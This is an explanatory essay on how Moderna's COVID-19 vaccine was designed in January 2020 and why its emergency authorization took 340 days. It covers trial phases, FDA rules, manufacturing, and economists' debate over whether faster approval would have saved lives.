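# Moderna's two-day vaccine design and eleven-month wait as a precedent in arguments about AI

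## What was designed in two days in January 2020

On 13 January 2020, the American biotechnology company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, settled the design of a vaccine against the new coronavirus then spreading in Wuhan, China. The virus's genome had been published two days earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, authorized the vaccine, mRNA-1273, for emergency use on 18 December 2020, 340 days after the design was settled.

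The journalist David Wallace-Wells made the gap famous in a December 2020 essay, and people now cite it in arguments about AI in two opposite ways. Some take it as proof that regulation causes deaths, and so as a warning against making AI companies wait for permission. Others take it as proof that fast thinking does not bring fast results, since even a brilliant design still has to go through trials and be manufactured. Both arguments depend on the word "designed", so it matters what Moderna had and what it still lacked on 13 January.

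### How an mRNA vaccine works

Most older vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus, or a piece of one, and the immune system builds its defences by reacting to it. An mRNA vaccine instead contains instructions for making one viral protein, which the recipient's own cells then produce.

The recipe is a strand of messenger RNA (mRNA). A cell stores its genes as DNA in the nucleus. To make a protein, it copies the gene for it into mRNA, which moves out of the nucleus. Molecular machines called ribosomes then travel along the strand, adding one amino acid to a growing chain for every three letters they pass. The finished chain folds into the protein. Ribosomes work just as well on a strand made in a factory, so a cell that receives mRNA for a viral protein will make that protein until the strand breaks down.

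mRNA-1273 encodes the spike protein, which juts out of the coronavirus's surface. The virus needs the spike to attach to a cell and fuse with it. The spike does not cause disease by itself, as the FDA explained when it authorized the vaccine, but it does set off an immune response. A vaccinated person who later catches the virus already has antibodies that stick to its spikes.

Common enzymes in the body destroy naked mRNA before it gets far, so Moderna packs it into lipid nanoparticles, tiny balls of fat that protect the strand and carry it into cells. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, Nature, 2020) describes the NIH and Moderna teams' version. The teams mixed four kinds of lipid with the RNA in an acidic solution, neutralized the mixture, added sugar to protect it in the freezer and filtered it to sterilize it.

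Very little of this depends on which protein the strand encodes. In Distillations' *Interview with Stéphane Bancel*, Bancel, Moderna's chief executive, compared the method to copying the instructions for a new protein and pasting them into the company's flu vaccine. The comparison fits the manufacturing. Corbett and colleagues estimate that producing the cell lines and first clinical-grade material for a conventional protein vaccine usually takes more than a year, while RNA takes weeks. But the comparison leaves out the choice of which protein sequence to use, and the virus's unmodified spike is not the best one.

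### From the genome to the finished sequence

Chinese scientists posted the genome online on 10 January, according to Corbett and colleagues, or 11 January, according to Moderna. Time zones probably explain the difference. The genome is about 30,000 letters long and closely related to that of the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, as the review *mRNA technology as one of the promising platforms for the SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* points out.

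The designers first had to pick a gene from the virus's genome, which was the easy part. They chose the gene for the spike, the main protein on the outside of the virus and the main target of neutralizing antibodies, which stop a virus from getting into cells. Earlier vaccine candidates against SARS and the related disease MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) had targeted the spike too.

The design also had to account for the spike's shape. Before infection, the spike is in a compact, spring-loaded form that biologists call the prefusion shape. On contact with a cell, it rearranges drastically, and the membranes of the virus and cell merge. Antibodies have to act before that happens, so a vaccine should present the spike in its prefusion shape. But a spike can spring open even without a cell to fuse with, and then it presents the wrong surfaces.

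The remedy was to change two of the spike's nearly 1,300 amino acids. The designers replaced the lysine and valine at positions 986 and 987 with two prolines, so the altered spike is called S-2P. Proline is unusually stiff, and according to Medical Xpress (2020), putting two of them near the top of the protein's central column makes part of the spring rigid, which keeps the spike shut. The designers left the rest of the protein unchanged, including the site where one of the body's enzymes normally cuts the spike and the tail that anchors it in a membrane. The tail lets a vaccinated cell display the spikes on its own surface.

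The last step was to write the RNA sequence. Most amino acids have several three-letter codes, so an enormous number of sequences can encode the same protein, and cells make more protein from some than from others. Moderna used a sequence chosen for good protein output. It has a stretch on either side that encodes no protein, and the RNA ends in a long run of the letter A.

Accounts of how long this took range from an hour to two days. "We did it in an hour," Stephen Hoge, Moderna's president, says in *Stephen Hoge, MD ’03*, a profile in the magazine of his old medical school, UCSF. Corbett and colleagues report that the two prolines were in place within 24 hours of the genome's release, and Bancel speaks of 48 hours. These accounts are compatible if Hoge counted only the time spent at the keyboard and Bancel counted the total time elapsed.

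According to the Nature paper, the team made the change on a computer and went ahead without running an experiment to confirm it. Other developers were more cautious. *Immunogenicity and efficacy of mRNA COVID-19 vaccine MRT5500 in preclinical animal models* describes how the makers of a rival mRNA vaccine tested several spikes in animals (the natural one, the two-proline one, one with the cutting site altered, one with both changes, and others) before choosing the version with both changes. Moderna and the NIH could skip that comparison because they had in effect already made it on a different virus.

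### The work behind the two days

That virus was MERS. Barney Graham, deputy director of the NIH's Vaccine Research Center, and his colleagues had been studying it under an approach they called prototype pathogen, in which researchers learn how to make a vaccine against one member of a virus family and expect most of what they learn to apply to new relatives. With Jason McLellan, a structural biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, they had found that two prolines at the matching position stabilized the spikes of MERS, the original SARS virus and a common human coronavirus. Kramer (2020), writing in National Geographic, reported that the effort to stabilize the spike took twelve years.

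Corbett and colleagues had also tested the idea as mRNA. They gave mice two injections, three weeks apart, of mRNA for the stabilized MERS spike, then infected them four weeks later with a normally lethal dose of MERS. The vaccine protected the mice, and higher doses protected them better. Mice on the smallest dose, a hundredth of a microgram, lost some weight and then recovered fully. The team had also tested two features later used in mRNA-1273. The stabilized spike produced a stronger antibody response than the natural one, and a spike anchored in the membrane did better than one that cells release.

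The RNA chemistry was older still. *Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?*, a history by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, dates the proposal to use mRNA as a drug to 1988. One big obstacle was that the body treats foreign RNA as a sign of infection and attacks it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania showed that altering uridine, one of RNA's four building blocks, lets the strand into cells without provoking that reaction. Leading journals had rejected their paper as an incremental improvement. In mRNA-1273, a modified form of uridine replaces every ordinary one.

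IFP concludes that a lack of money held mRNA vaccines back more than any gap in understanding did. That may be right, but IFP made that judgment after the vaccines had worked, and it concedes that the earlier doubts were reasonable given what people knew then. Bancel recalls telling his wife, when he joined Moderna in 2011, that the idea had a five percent chance of working.

By January 2020 the odds looked better. Since December 2015, Moderna had put nine vaccines into human trials, against influenza strains, Zika, cytomegalovirus and other infections, and had revised its manufacturing process five or six times. Moderna reported in February 2020 that its plant in Norwood, Massachusetts, had made more than 100 batches for clinical trials. But none of the viruses it listed was a coronavirus, its most advanced vaccine had reached only mid-stage trials, and no regulator had approved any mRNA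 product.

Finally, the people already knew each other. Friel (2021), in *How UT Research Led to the Development of the COVID-19 Vaccine*, recounts that Graham called McLellan on 6 January, before anyone outside China had seen the genome, while McLellan was in a Utah shop waiting for his snowboarding boots to be fitted. When Bancel emailed to ask about the outbreak, Graham replied, "If it's a coronavirus, we know what to do." Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that on 10 January, before they had the sequence, Graham proposed to Hamilton Bennett, who ran Moderna's vaccine programs, that they treat the new virus as a dry run to see how fast the two organizations could respond to a real pandemic.

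Only the spike gene of this particular virus and the RNA sequence that Moderna wrote from it were new that weekend. The choice of target, the two prolines, the modified uridine, the fat particles and the factory were all years old. It is quite believable that the new part took an hour. Hoge makes the same point about his own anecdote, crediting "two to three decades of work".

This also means that the two-day timeline was specific to coronaviruses and would not apply to every new virus. Scientists have had HIV's genome since the 1980s, but the vaccine candidates of the following decades failed one after another. According to IFP, Merck's candidate had no effect in a trial that ended in 2007 and may have made infection more likely in some recipients. Corbett and colleagues count 24 other virus families that infect humans and argue for doing the same groundwork on them in advance.

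### A sequence on a computer and a vaccine in a vial

On 13 January 2020, Moderna had a vaccine design in a text file. To turn it into something a nurse could inject, the company had to make a DNA template, copy the template into RNA with an enzyme, cap and purify the strands, wrap them in lipid, fill vials, and test the contents for purity and contamination. The first vials left for the NIH on 24 February, 42 days after the design. Some people who cite the case say that the world "had the vaccine" in January, but 24 February is the earliest date on which that claim is defensible, and even then it covers only a small batch for a first trial of 45 people.

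Moderna was not the only group with a design. Dan Barouch's laboratory at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had drawn one up as an academic exercise soon after the genome appeared, and it became the basis of a partnership with Johnson & Johnson. The foundation that paid for Moderna's first batch announced money for two other groups on the same day. Many experts thought the technology behind the Oxford vaccine was more promising. Without tests, no one in February could have told mRNA-1273 from the candidates that later disappointed, so the reasoning for injecting people with it then would have applied to those candidates too.

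The vaccine also had to be checked for a specific danger, that it could make a later infection worse. Some earlier vaccines made from whole killed virus, against measles and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), had done this in children, and researchers had seen something similar in animals given experimental SARS vaccines. Corbett and colleagues tested for it by giving some mice too little mRNA-1273 to protect them fully and then infecting them. They found no sign of worse disease. This was reassuring, but it was a result in mice, and it came after 13 January. On that date, Hoge says, nobody knew whether the vaccine was effective or even safe.

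### Trial phases, authorization and approval

The FDA's *Vaccine Development* sets out the standard steps for testing a vaccine. Preclinical work in the laboratory and in animals comes first. A phase 1 trial then gives the vaccine to between 20 and 100 people, most of them healthy, at increasing doses, mainly to check safety and get an early look at the immune response. Phase 2 compares doses in hundreds of people of more varied health and background. Neither phase is big enough to show whether the vaccine prevents disease, so in phase 3 thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a control such as a placebo, and researchers count how many in each group fall ill. The phases can overlap, and the FDA sets no fixed timetable for them.

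Normally a company that has finished all three applies for approval (licensure), which lets it market the vaccine. Emergency use authorization is a lesser permission that the FDA can grant to an unapproved product during a declared emergency if no adequate approved alternative exists, the product "may be effective", and its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.

Read literally, "may be effective" is a low standard, and a vaccine with good phase 2 results might meet it. The FDA set a higher standard for COVID-19 vaccines. Its October 2020 guidance required at least one well-designed phase 3 trial with clear and compelling results. According to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained*, the agency also expected at least half of the vaccinated volunteers in that trial to have at least two months of follow-up after their last dose. The law let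 the FDA choose the two-month period, which is why people who think the wait was too long tend to criticize requirements like this one.

mRNA-1273 received its emergency authorization on those terms in December 2020. Full approval, under the brand name Spikevax, followed only in January 2022. It rested on longer follow-up of about 28,000 trial participants, in whom the vaccine was 93% effective against COVID-19 and 98% effective against severe disease, according to CIDRAP's *FDA fully approves Moderna COVID vaccine, Spikevax*. By then people had received hundreds of millions of doses under the emergency permission.

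## Where the eleven months went

The 340 days between the design and the emergency authorization fall into five stages. The dates below come from Moderna, NIH and FDA documents.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design to first injection | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | Moderna makes and tests a first batch; the NIH prepares a trial |
| First injection to start of phase 3 | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Phase 1 and much of phase 2 |
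| Start of phase 3 to first efficacy result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 | 30,000 volunteers get injections, and researchers wait for some to fall ill |
| Result to application | 16 to 30 November | 14 | Safety follow-up passes two months; Moderna assembles its file |
| Application to authorization | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | The FDA reviews the file |
| Total | | 340 | |

An Asterisk article by the statistician Witold Więcek gives a different count, 270 days from the first injection to authorization. It counts from Moderna's first injection, but 270 days later is 11 December, when the FDA authorized the rival vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. Moderna's vaccine was authorized 277 days after its first injection.

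### The first batch and the early trials

According to Moderna (2020), the company finished its first batch on 7 February, 25 days after settling the design. It spent 17 more days testing the batch before shipping it on 24 February. The NIH gave the first injection 21 days after that.

The phase 1 trial had 45 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 55, in three groups of 15. Each group received a different dose (25, 100 or 250 micrograms), and each volunteer was to have two injections 28 days apart. Nobody received a placebo, because the aim was to find a tolerable dose that produced antibodies. The researchers first injected four people at each of the two lower doses, then the rest of those groups. They started on the highest dose only after a week had passed without serious problems. The last volunteer had a first injection on 14 April.

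After the second injection, every volunteer tested had antibodies that could neutralize the virus. Three of the 14 people who took the highest dose twice had a severe reaction, such as a high fever. Moderna took the middle dose, 100 micrograms, into phase 3. *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020), from the NIH's infectious disease institute (NIAID), explains that people generally tolerated this dose well and that their blood neutralized the virus at least as well as the blood of recovered patients.

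In phase 2, 600 people received either a placebo or one of two doses of the vaccine. Moderna had planned to start the phase once the FDA accepted the paperwork and phase 1 safety data were in. The first volunteers had their injections on 29 May, and enrolment closed on 8 July. Phase 3 began 19 days later, before the last phase 2 volunteers were due their second injection, so Moderna was already running trial stages in parallel.

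The good antibody results were encouraging, but they did not show that the vaccine prevented COVID-19, because nobody yet knew what level of antibodies was enough to protect a person.

### Why phase 3 had to wait for infections

In phase 3, about 30,000 adults at 99 American sites received two injections of either mRNA-1273 or salt water, and neither they nor the investigators knew which. The volunteers then went back to their ordinary lives, and the researchers waited to see who caught the virus. The researchers could not tell who had been exposed, so they had to measure protection by comparing how many people fell ill in each group.

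According to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020), the trial's main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second injection. The injections were 28 days apart, so a volunteer could not contribute a case until 42 days after joining, which was 7 September for those who joined on the first day.

The trial had no fixed end date. The plan called for a final analysis after 151 cases of Covid-19 among participants, with earlier analyses at 53 and 106. NIAID warned in July that it was difficult to predict how long this would take, because it depended on the epidemic. To reach those numbers sooner, investigators used forecasts of local outbreaks to decide which sites should recruit first.

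Suppose, for illustration, that one unvaccinated person in 1,000 falls ill each week and that the vaccine prevents 95% of cases. With 15,000 people in each group, about 15 people on placebo and one vaccinated person fall ill every week. The trial reaches 53 cases in a little over three weeks and 151 in just under ten. The next table shows how these times change with the size of the trial and the spread of the virus.

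| Volunteers (half on placebo) | Hypothetical weekly illness rate without vaccine | Weeks to 53 cases | Weeks to 151 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 34 | 96 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 7 | 19 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 10 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 5 |

A trial of 600 people, the same size as phase 2, would take more than three years to reach 53 cases even at the highest of these rates.

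Więcek writes that doubling the number of participants will halve the expected length of a trial. That holds for the weeks in the table, but every volunteer still needs 42 days before their illnesses count, and recruiting more people takes time. Moderna took 87 days to enrol its 30,000 participants.

The epidemic got worse during the autumn, so the trial gathered cases faster. By 7 November there were 95 confirmed cases that counted, plus 18 that a committee had not yet judged. By 21 November there were 196. The trial gained about 80 cases in two weeks, after gathering 113 in the previous two months. Some of the increase came from late joiners passing their 42nd day, but most volunteers had already passed it.

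### How 95 cases give 94.5%

The first result, which the NIH and Moderna announced on 16 November, rested on those 95 cases. Ninety were in the placebo group and five in the vaccinated group. Vaccine efficacy is the share of cases that vaccination prevents, so the calculation compares the risk in the two groups:

- Risk with vaccine: 5 cases among 13,934 people, or 0.036%.
- Risk with placebo: 90 cases among 13,883 people, or 0.648%.
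- Ratio of the two: 0.055.
- Efficacy: 1 − 0.055 = 0.945, or 94.5%.

The groups were so close in size that dividing 5 by 90 gives nearly the same answer. The official figure is also 94.5%, and it comes from a statistical model that accounts for how long each person was in the trial.

The first efficacy estimate was based on only 95 cases, 5 in the vaccinated group and 90 on placebo, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 86.5% to 97.8%. The FDA had asked for an efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the interval above 30%. A vaccine that was 50% effective would have produced roughly 32 vaccinated cases and 63 on placebo, so the actual split was far too lopsided to be luck. A later analysis of 196 cases, 11 vaccinated and 185 on placebo, put efficacy at 94.1%.

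The evidence on severe illness was more limited. NIAID's *Promising Interim Results from Clinical Trial of NIH-Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reported 11 severe cases, all in the placebo group. The FDA's reviewers later found a severe case in the vaccinated group, a person over 65 who went to hospital two months after the second dose. The hospital's test had been negative, and the positive result of an earlier test at another laboratory reached the investigators too late for the analysis.

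### The slowdown in enrolment

Moderna could have filled the trial sooner. By 4 September it had enrolled 21,411 people, up from 17,000 a week before, and it expected to finish that month, The Jerusalem Post reported. But its recruitment contractors had not enrolled enough Black, Latino and Native American participants to determine how well the vaccine worked in those groups, according to Reuters (2020). Moderna slowed enrolment and told its sites to focus on minority volunteers. Bancel said he would rather have a more diverse trial and "take one extra week", Banerjee reported.

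At its early September pace, Moderna would have enrolled all 30,000 volunteers in about two more weeks. It finished on 22 October, nearly five weeks later than that pace implied. The NIH had expected enrolment to take about three months from the start, and it did, so the slowdown only erased Moderna's lead over the original schedule.

The slowdown probably delayed the vaccine very little. Anyone who joined after 26 September joined too late to contribute a case by 7 November, and those who joined shortly before could contribute only a few days' worth of cases. The change did improve the evidence. People from minority groups made up 37% of the volunteers and 20 of the first 95 cases, and all 20 had received the placebo.

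### The two-month safety rule

In the autumn, the FDA demanded that half the volunteers have at least two months of follow-up, and it gave two reasons. Harmful reactions that a vaccine could plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves some margin. A shorter period would also have left open the possibility that protection faded almost at once.

The rule let Moderna calculate its earliest application date well in advance. Fierce Pharma's *Moderna CEO says coronavirus vaccine won't be ready for FDA* reported that the 15,000th volunteer had a second injection on 25 September, so Bancel gave 25 November as the earliest date. That volunteer had joined before Moderna slowed enrolment, which is another reason to think the slowdown did little harm.

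Bancel's estimate was nearly exact. Moderna's *mRNA-1273 Sponsor Briefing Document Addendum* (2020) reports a median follow-up of 63 days on 25 November, so the median reached two months around 23 November.

After the efficacy result came out on 16 November, the rule can have blocked an application for about a week at most, and it may not have caused any delay. On the day of the result, Moderna (2020) expected its application to rest on the final analysis as well as the longer follow-up, and the data for that analysis ran to 21 November. The application it sent on the 30th still relied mainly on data from 7 and 11 November, with a median of seven weeks' follow-up. Moderna had needed almost three weeks to turn those data into an application, and Bancel told Fortune (2020) that the company had been "working nonstop" on it. Moderna might have gone faster without the rule, but preparing the application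 seems to have limited it more than the rule did.

A direct delay is more likely in Pfizer's case. Pfizer announced its first result, from 94 cases, the week before Moderna did, as BuzzFeed News reported. Pfizer applied on 20 November, according to RAPS (2020), a society for regulatory professionals. Any direct delay was therefore at most eleven days, and some of that time must also have gone on paperwork.

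The rule may also have delayed both companies indirectly. Więcek argues that it made early looks at the data largely irrelevant, because the trials would run until November whatever the results. Moderna's first look was due at 53 cases but happened at 95. Judging by how quickly cases were rising, the trial probably passed 53 in the second half of October. If Moderna would otherwise have analysed the data then, which is a guess, the rule could have delayed it by two or three weeks.

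Więcek also objects to basing the rule on half the participants, whatever the size of the trial, and Moderna's figures support him. By 11 November, 3,894 vaccinated people had two months of follow-up, which would have been enough in a trial a quarter of the size. Moderna had to wait because it had also recruited thousands of people later, even though adding them did not weaken the safety evidence from the early volunteers.

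### The eighteen days of review

The FDA's staff checked the trial data themselves and inspected nine of the trial's sites. They found problems in how two of the sites had run the study, but those two had only 2.5% of the volunteers and one Covid case, in the placebo group, so leaving them out made no real difference to the results. Staff also reviewed the records of every factory involved and visited one.

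During the review, Moderna sent the FDA its final efficacy analysis on 4 December and the longer safety follow-up on 7 December. The FDA had validated the new data files by 8 December. It checked them less thoroughly than the first set, but considered that the two sets together met its expectation of two months of follow-up.

An outside advisory committee met on 17 December, and the FDA authorized the vaccine the next day. Medical Xpress' *Advisory committee votes to recommend EUA for Moderna vaccine* (2020) reported 20 votes in favour and one abstention. The FDA's memorandum gives the vote as "20-1 (with 1 abstention)", which looks like an error.

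### Making the doses

Moderna began large-scale production while the trials were still going on, because the US government had taken on much of the financial risk. Operation Warp Speed, a program run mainly by the health and defense departments, paid to produce doses that would have been worthless if the vaccine had failed.

The government committed $955 million to developing mRNA-1273 and covered all of Moderna's allowable costs under that contract. It also agreed to pay up to $1.525 billion for doses, as Moderna reported in November. By December the total had grown to $4.1 billion, which covered research, development and 200 million doses. Pfizer accepted a $1.95 billion purchase contract but no Warp Speed money for research.

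Moderna also needed other companies to help make the vaccine. Before it had any efficacy result, it had hired the Swiss manufacturer Lonza for large-scale production, and Catalent and the Spanish company ROVI to fill the vials.

The 45 people in phase 1 needed about 11 milligrams of RNA in total, the vaccinated half of phase 3 needed about 3 grams, and twenty million doses contain 2 kilograms. Moderna changed its manufacturing process to make larger batches, and then had to show that the RNA and the finished vaccine matched what the phase 3 volunteers had received. It compared at least three lots of each from the old scale with at least three from the new.

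On the day it applied for authorization, Moderna (2020) expected to have about 20 million doses available in the United States by the end of December. At two doses each, that was enough for 10 million people, or roughly one American adult in 25. *Moderna says its vaccine is 94.5% effective in preventing COVID-19* (Steenhuysen and Erman, 2020) reported that, with Pfizer's supply, the country might have as many as 60 million doses in 2020. Even after authorization, most people would have to wait until 2021, when Moderna planned to make between 500 million and a billion doses.

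### Review, evidence and production

Of the 340 days between the vaccine's design and its authorization, at least 245 (72%) were spent gathering the trial data behind the decision, from the first injection to the first efficacy result. The regulator's review took 18 days, or about 5%, from application to decision. Production delayed the other work only at the beginning, when Moderna spent 42 days making, testing and shipping the first batch.

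That leaves 35 days. The NIH took 21 of them to start the phase 1 trial after the vials left Moderna. The other 14 fell between the efficacy result and the application. They count partly as evidence and partly as paperwork, because safety follow-up continued while Moderna prepared its file.

These figures count each day under whatever was holding up the next step, but much of the work overlapped. Manufacturers prepared factories and made doses during the trials. Volunteers kept reporting symptoms while the FDA read the application, so the second set of data could arrive a week into the review.

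The FDA also influenced the trials that came before its 18-day final review. It had to accept the paperwork for phase 2 and clear the plan for phase 3, and it chose the efficacy standard and the length of the safety follow-up. Skipping the final review would have saved 18 days at most. Saving more time would have required running the trials differently or letting people have the vaccine before the trials were finished.

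## Whether the vaccine could have come sooner

Critics of the wait proposed both kinds of change, and some also wanted governments to pay for factories and doses much earlier. Several built their arguments on David Wallace-Wells's *We Had the Vaccine the Whole Time* (2020), the New York magazine essay that made the gap famous.

Wallace-Wells claims less in the essay than its title suggests. He writes that throughout the American epidemic, which had by then killed more than 250,000 people, "we had the tools we needed to prevent it". But in the next paragraph he says he would not have let Moderna roll the vaccine out in February, or even in May, when the first phase 1 results came in. He also asks whether the vaccine could have gone from design to use faster, and answers "probably not", given the vaccine infrastructure of 2020.

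Florian Krammer, a vaccine scientist at Mount Sinai in New York, has said that researchers could prepare for the next pandemic by developing vaccines against 50 to 100 viruses, enough to cover every virus family likely to cause one, and taking them through early safety trials before any outbreak. At $20 million to $30 million each, the vaccines would cost $1 billion to $3 billion in total. When a relative of one of those viruses appeared, scientists would adapt the nearest vaccine and could finish testing it in about three months.

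Krammer's three-month schedule, if started on 13 January 2020, would have ended on 13 April, before most of the deaths. But it leaves out mass production and allows only ten weeks for a phase 3 trial, if regulators want one. For a trial to end on 13 April, investigators would have had to pick their sites in early February, when hardly anyone in the United States was catching the virus. A trial in New York would have coincided with the city's severe spring outbreak. In most other American cities, it would probably have ended with too few cases to show whether the vaccine worked.

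### Selling early and buying early

David Henderson, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, quoted the passage about February and May on Econlib, an economics website, and replied that he wanted "not only to suggest that but to advocate that". He drew on a plan by his colleague John Cochrane, under which Moderna could have sold mRNA-1273 from 14 January with a label saying it was totally untested. Buyers would sign consent forms and be entered in a national database while randomized trials continued, and the FDA would later approve whatever merited it.

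Cochrane (2021), in *Vaccines at NR*, describes a slightly different rule, under which sales start "as soon as the drug is safe", and predicts that the pandemic "would have been over by midsummer". Moderna had nothing to sell on 14 January, as the economist Scott Sumner pointed out in a comment on Henderson's post. The first human safety results came in May, so Cochrane's rule leaves about two months to make and deliver enough vaccine to end an epidemic by midsummer.

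Alex Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen, economists at George Mason University who write the blog Marginal Revolution, also wanted the FDA to stop holding up vaccines, but they wanted the government to spend heavily. In his review of the year in Marginal Revolution (2020), Tabarrok recalls working with the economist Michael Kremer on incentives to increase vaccine supply while he "repeatedly demanded that the FDA move faster". Under the supply plan, which Tabarrok explains in *The economic way of thinking in a pandemic*, governments would pay companies to build factories before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked, and would guarantee to buy any that won approval. Operation Warp Speed adopted these ideas.

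Cochrane thinks investors would have paid for early production if they had not expected governments to hold prices down. Tabarrok argues that the epidemic was costing the American economy billions of dollars a day, and that a vaccine company could collect only a small fraction of what it saved everyone else. Tabarrok's argument is stronger, because even if Moderna had been free to set its own prices, it could not have charged the people whom its customers would otherwise have infected.

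By the end of 2020, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wrote weekly summaries of the epidemic, was less concerned with the authorization date. In mid-December he put the latest hold-ups at a few days, which had "doubtless killed a few people" without changing the overall course of events. He was angrier that the FDA had taken until December to allow an over-the-counter home test, and that the country planned to give some people second doses while others had none. Tabarrok made the same argument about doses. If one dose is 80% effective and two are 95% effective, giving one dose each to two people provides more total protection (2 × 0.8 = 1.6) than giving both to one person (0.95). Mowshowitz first misread a table and put one dose at 87%, which his readers corrected, but the argument works with either number. Britain did delay second doses, which required no change to the trials, and Tabarrok cites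 an estimate that this saved 10,000 lives there.

The boldest date comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues in *My vaccine crackpottery* that a well-run civilization would have tested and approved the first vaccines by March or April 2020, while putting trillions of dollars into manufacturing. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, so meeting his date would have required human trials to begin weeks earlier and finish almost at once. Aaronson blames the attitudes of society as a whole. He doubts that any one company, agency or official could have sped things up very much, because the rest of the system would have ostracized whoever tried. He adds that there is "an excellent chance that I'm wrong".

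### The estimates of lives lost

In *The FDA's Deadly Caution*, an article for the free-market research institute AIER, Henderson and Charles Hooper estimated how many deaths three versions of the free-market plan would have prevented. They divided the 297,000 American deaths up to that point by the 280 days of the epidemic to get roughly 1,000 a day, then multiplied that by the number of days they thought each version would have cut from the epidemic.

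Maxwell Tabarrok, another writer who thinks the delay caused many deaths, built two models in 2022. The first takes the actual weekly record of how many Americans had received two doses and shifts it to earlier dates. In the official data he used, unvaccinated people died of Covid at about 16.6 times the rate of vaccinated people. So if an earlier start means an extra 10% of the population is vaccinated in a given week, the model removes about 9.4% of that week's deaths. It does not account for the infections that vaccinated people no longer pass on.

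His second model includes them. It sorts the population into those who can catch the virus, those who have it and those who have recovered or died, and calculates how people move between these groups. It also accounts for new variants, the seasons and people growing more careful when deaths rise.

| Assumed start of vaccination in 2020 | Hooper and Henderson | Maxwell Tabarrok, first model | Maxwell Tabarrok, second model |
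|---|---|---|---|
| April | 240,000 | 221,000 | 561,000 |
| July | 160,000 | 157,000 | 405,000 |
| August | no estimate | 130,000 | 350,000 |
| Mid-November | 30,000 | 17,000 | 112,000 |

The figures are American lives saved. Hooper and Henderson count only the length of the delay, while Maxwell Tabarrok follows the epidemic into 2022, so the first two columns are close partly by chance. Tabarrok considers August the most likely date a faster system could have achieved.

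All of these figures depend on doses that did not exist. The real rollout started in December with a stock that Pfizer and Moderna had spent months making, and an August rollout would have needed the same stock by August. In an Atlantic article excerpted by Hot Air, Brendan Borrell, who wrote a book about the vaccine race, reported that at the end of September Pfizer's chief executive hoped to have hundreds of thousands of doses in October and a few million in November. Production grew more slowly than he expected.

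Maxwell Tabarrok replies that manufacturers would have moved faster if they had expected an early decision, and he lists spare capacity for glass vials, needles and adjuvants (ingredients that strengthen the immune response to some vaccines). But mRNA-1273 contains no adjuvant, and extra vials would not have helped a company that was still learning to make its RNA in large batches. His argument is much stronger for the last few weeks of the wait, when the government had 6.4 million Pfizer doses ready to ship within a day of authorization.

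Russia's experience also suggests that supply would have been the limit. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before any phase 3 result. But as a commenter on Aaronson's post noted, the Russians had trouble mass-producing it and began giving it to the general population only in December, the same month as the United States. Tabarrok and Kremer's plan might have increased supply if governments had adopted it in February or March, but it is hard to say by how much, since nobody had made an mRNA vaccine on that scale before.

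### Whether anyone knew it would work

Wallace-Wells asked scientists whether the results had surprised them, and all said they had expected the vaccines to be safe and effective. Their answers lend some support to the people who wanted to move sooner. But he put the question after the results were in, and confident expectations had already proved wrong once that year.

On 28 March 2020 the FDA gave emergency authorization to hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors had reason to think would help Covid patients. It did not help, and Wallace-Wells reports that it raised the risk of death. The FDA withdrew the authorization in June. The episode shows the risk of acting on thin evidence, but it is not a close parallel to the vaccine. Hydroxychloroquine was an existing drug that doctors tried on Covid patients, whereas the design of mRNA-1273 drew on years of work on related viruses.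 The vaccine was also meant for healthy people rather than people who were already ill, which calls for more caution about safety.

The German company CureVac is a much closer comparison. Its vaccine was also mRNA in fat particles and encoded the full spike with the same two prolines. In November 2020 CureVac reported that volunteers in its first trial had antibody levels similar to those of people who had recovered from Covid, the kind of evidence Moderna had in the summer. Its phase 3 trial, in about 40,000 people, ended in June 2021 with an efficacy of 48%, just below the FDA's minimum of 50%.

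CureVac blamed new variants, which caused nearly all the cases in its trial and probably explain some of the shortfall. But other mRNA vaccines protected better against the same variants. CureVac used ordinary uridine and a 12-microgram dose, while Moderna used modified uridine and a 100-microgram dose. Many scientists suspect that one or both of CureVac's choices made its vaccine less effective. In the summer of 2020, a well-informed person might have preferred Moderna's version, but could not have known that it would prevent about twice as many cases as CureVac's.

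Early antibody results did reveal some failures. Merck dropped both of its Covid vaccines in January 2021 because they produced weaker responses than infection does. A rule that allowed sales after good phase 1 results would have kept those two off the market but allowed the sale of CureVac's.

A vaccine that prevents half of all cases is much better than none. In October 2020, however, the FDA's Doran Fink warned that a weakly effective vaccine "could result in more harm than good", as Wolfe (2020) recalls in *Testimony Before the FDA’s Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee*. It might, for example, persuade people that they can safely stop taking precautions. That worry seems overdone for a vaccine with an honest label, and officials had made a similar argument against masks that spring, which Wallace-Wells calls perhaps the year's most consequential mistake. Losing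 scarce factory time to the wrong vaccine is a more serious problem. Maxwell Tabarrok, though impatient, accepts that authorities needed to know which candidates worked before committing production to them.

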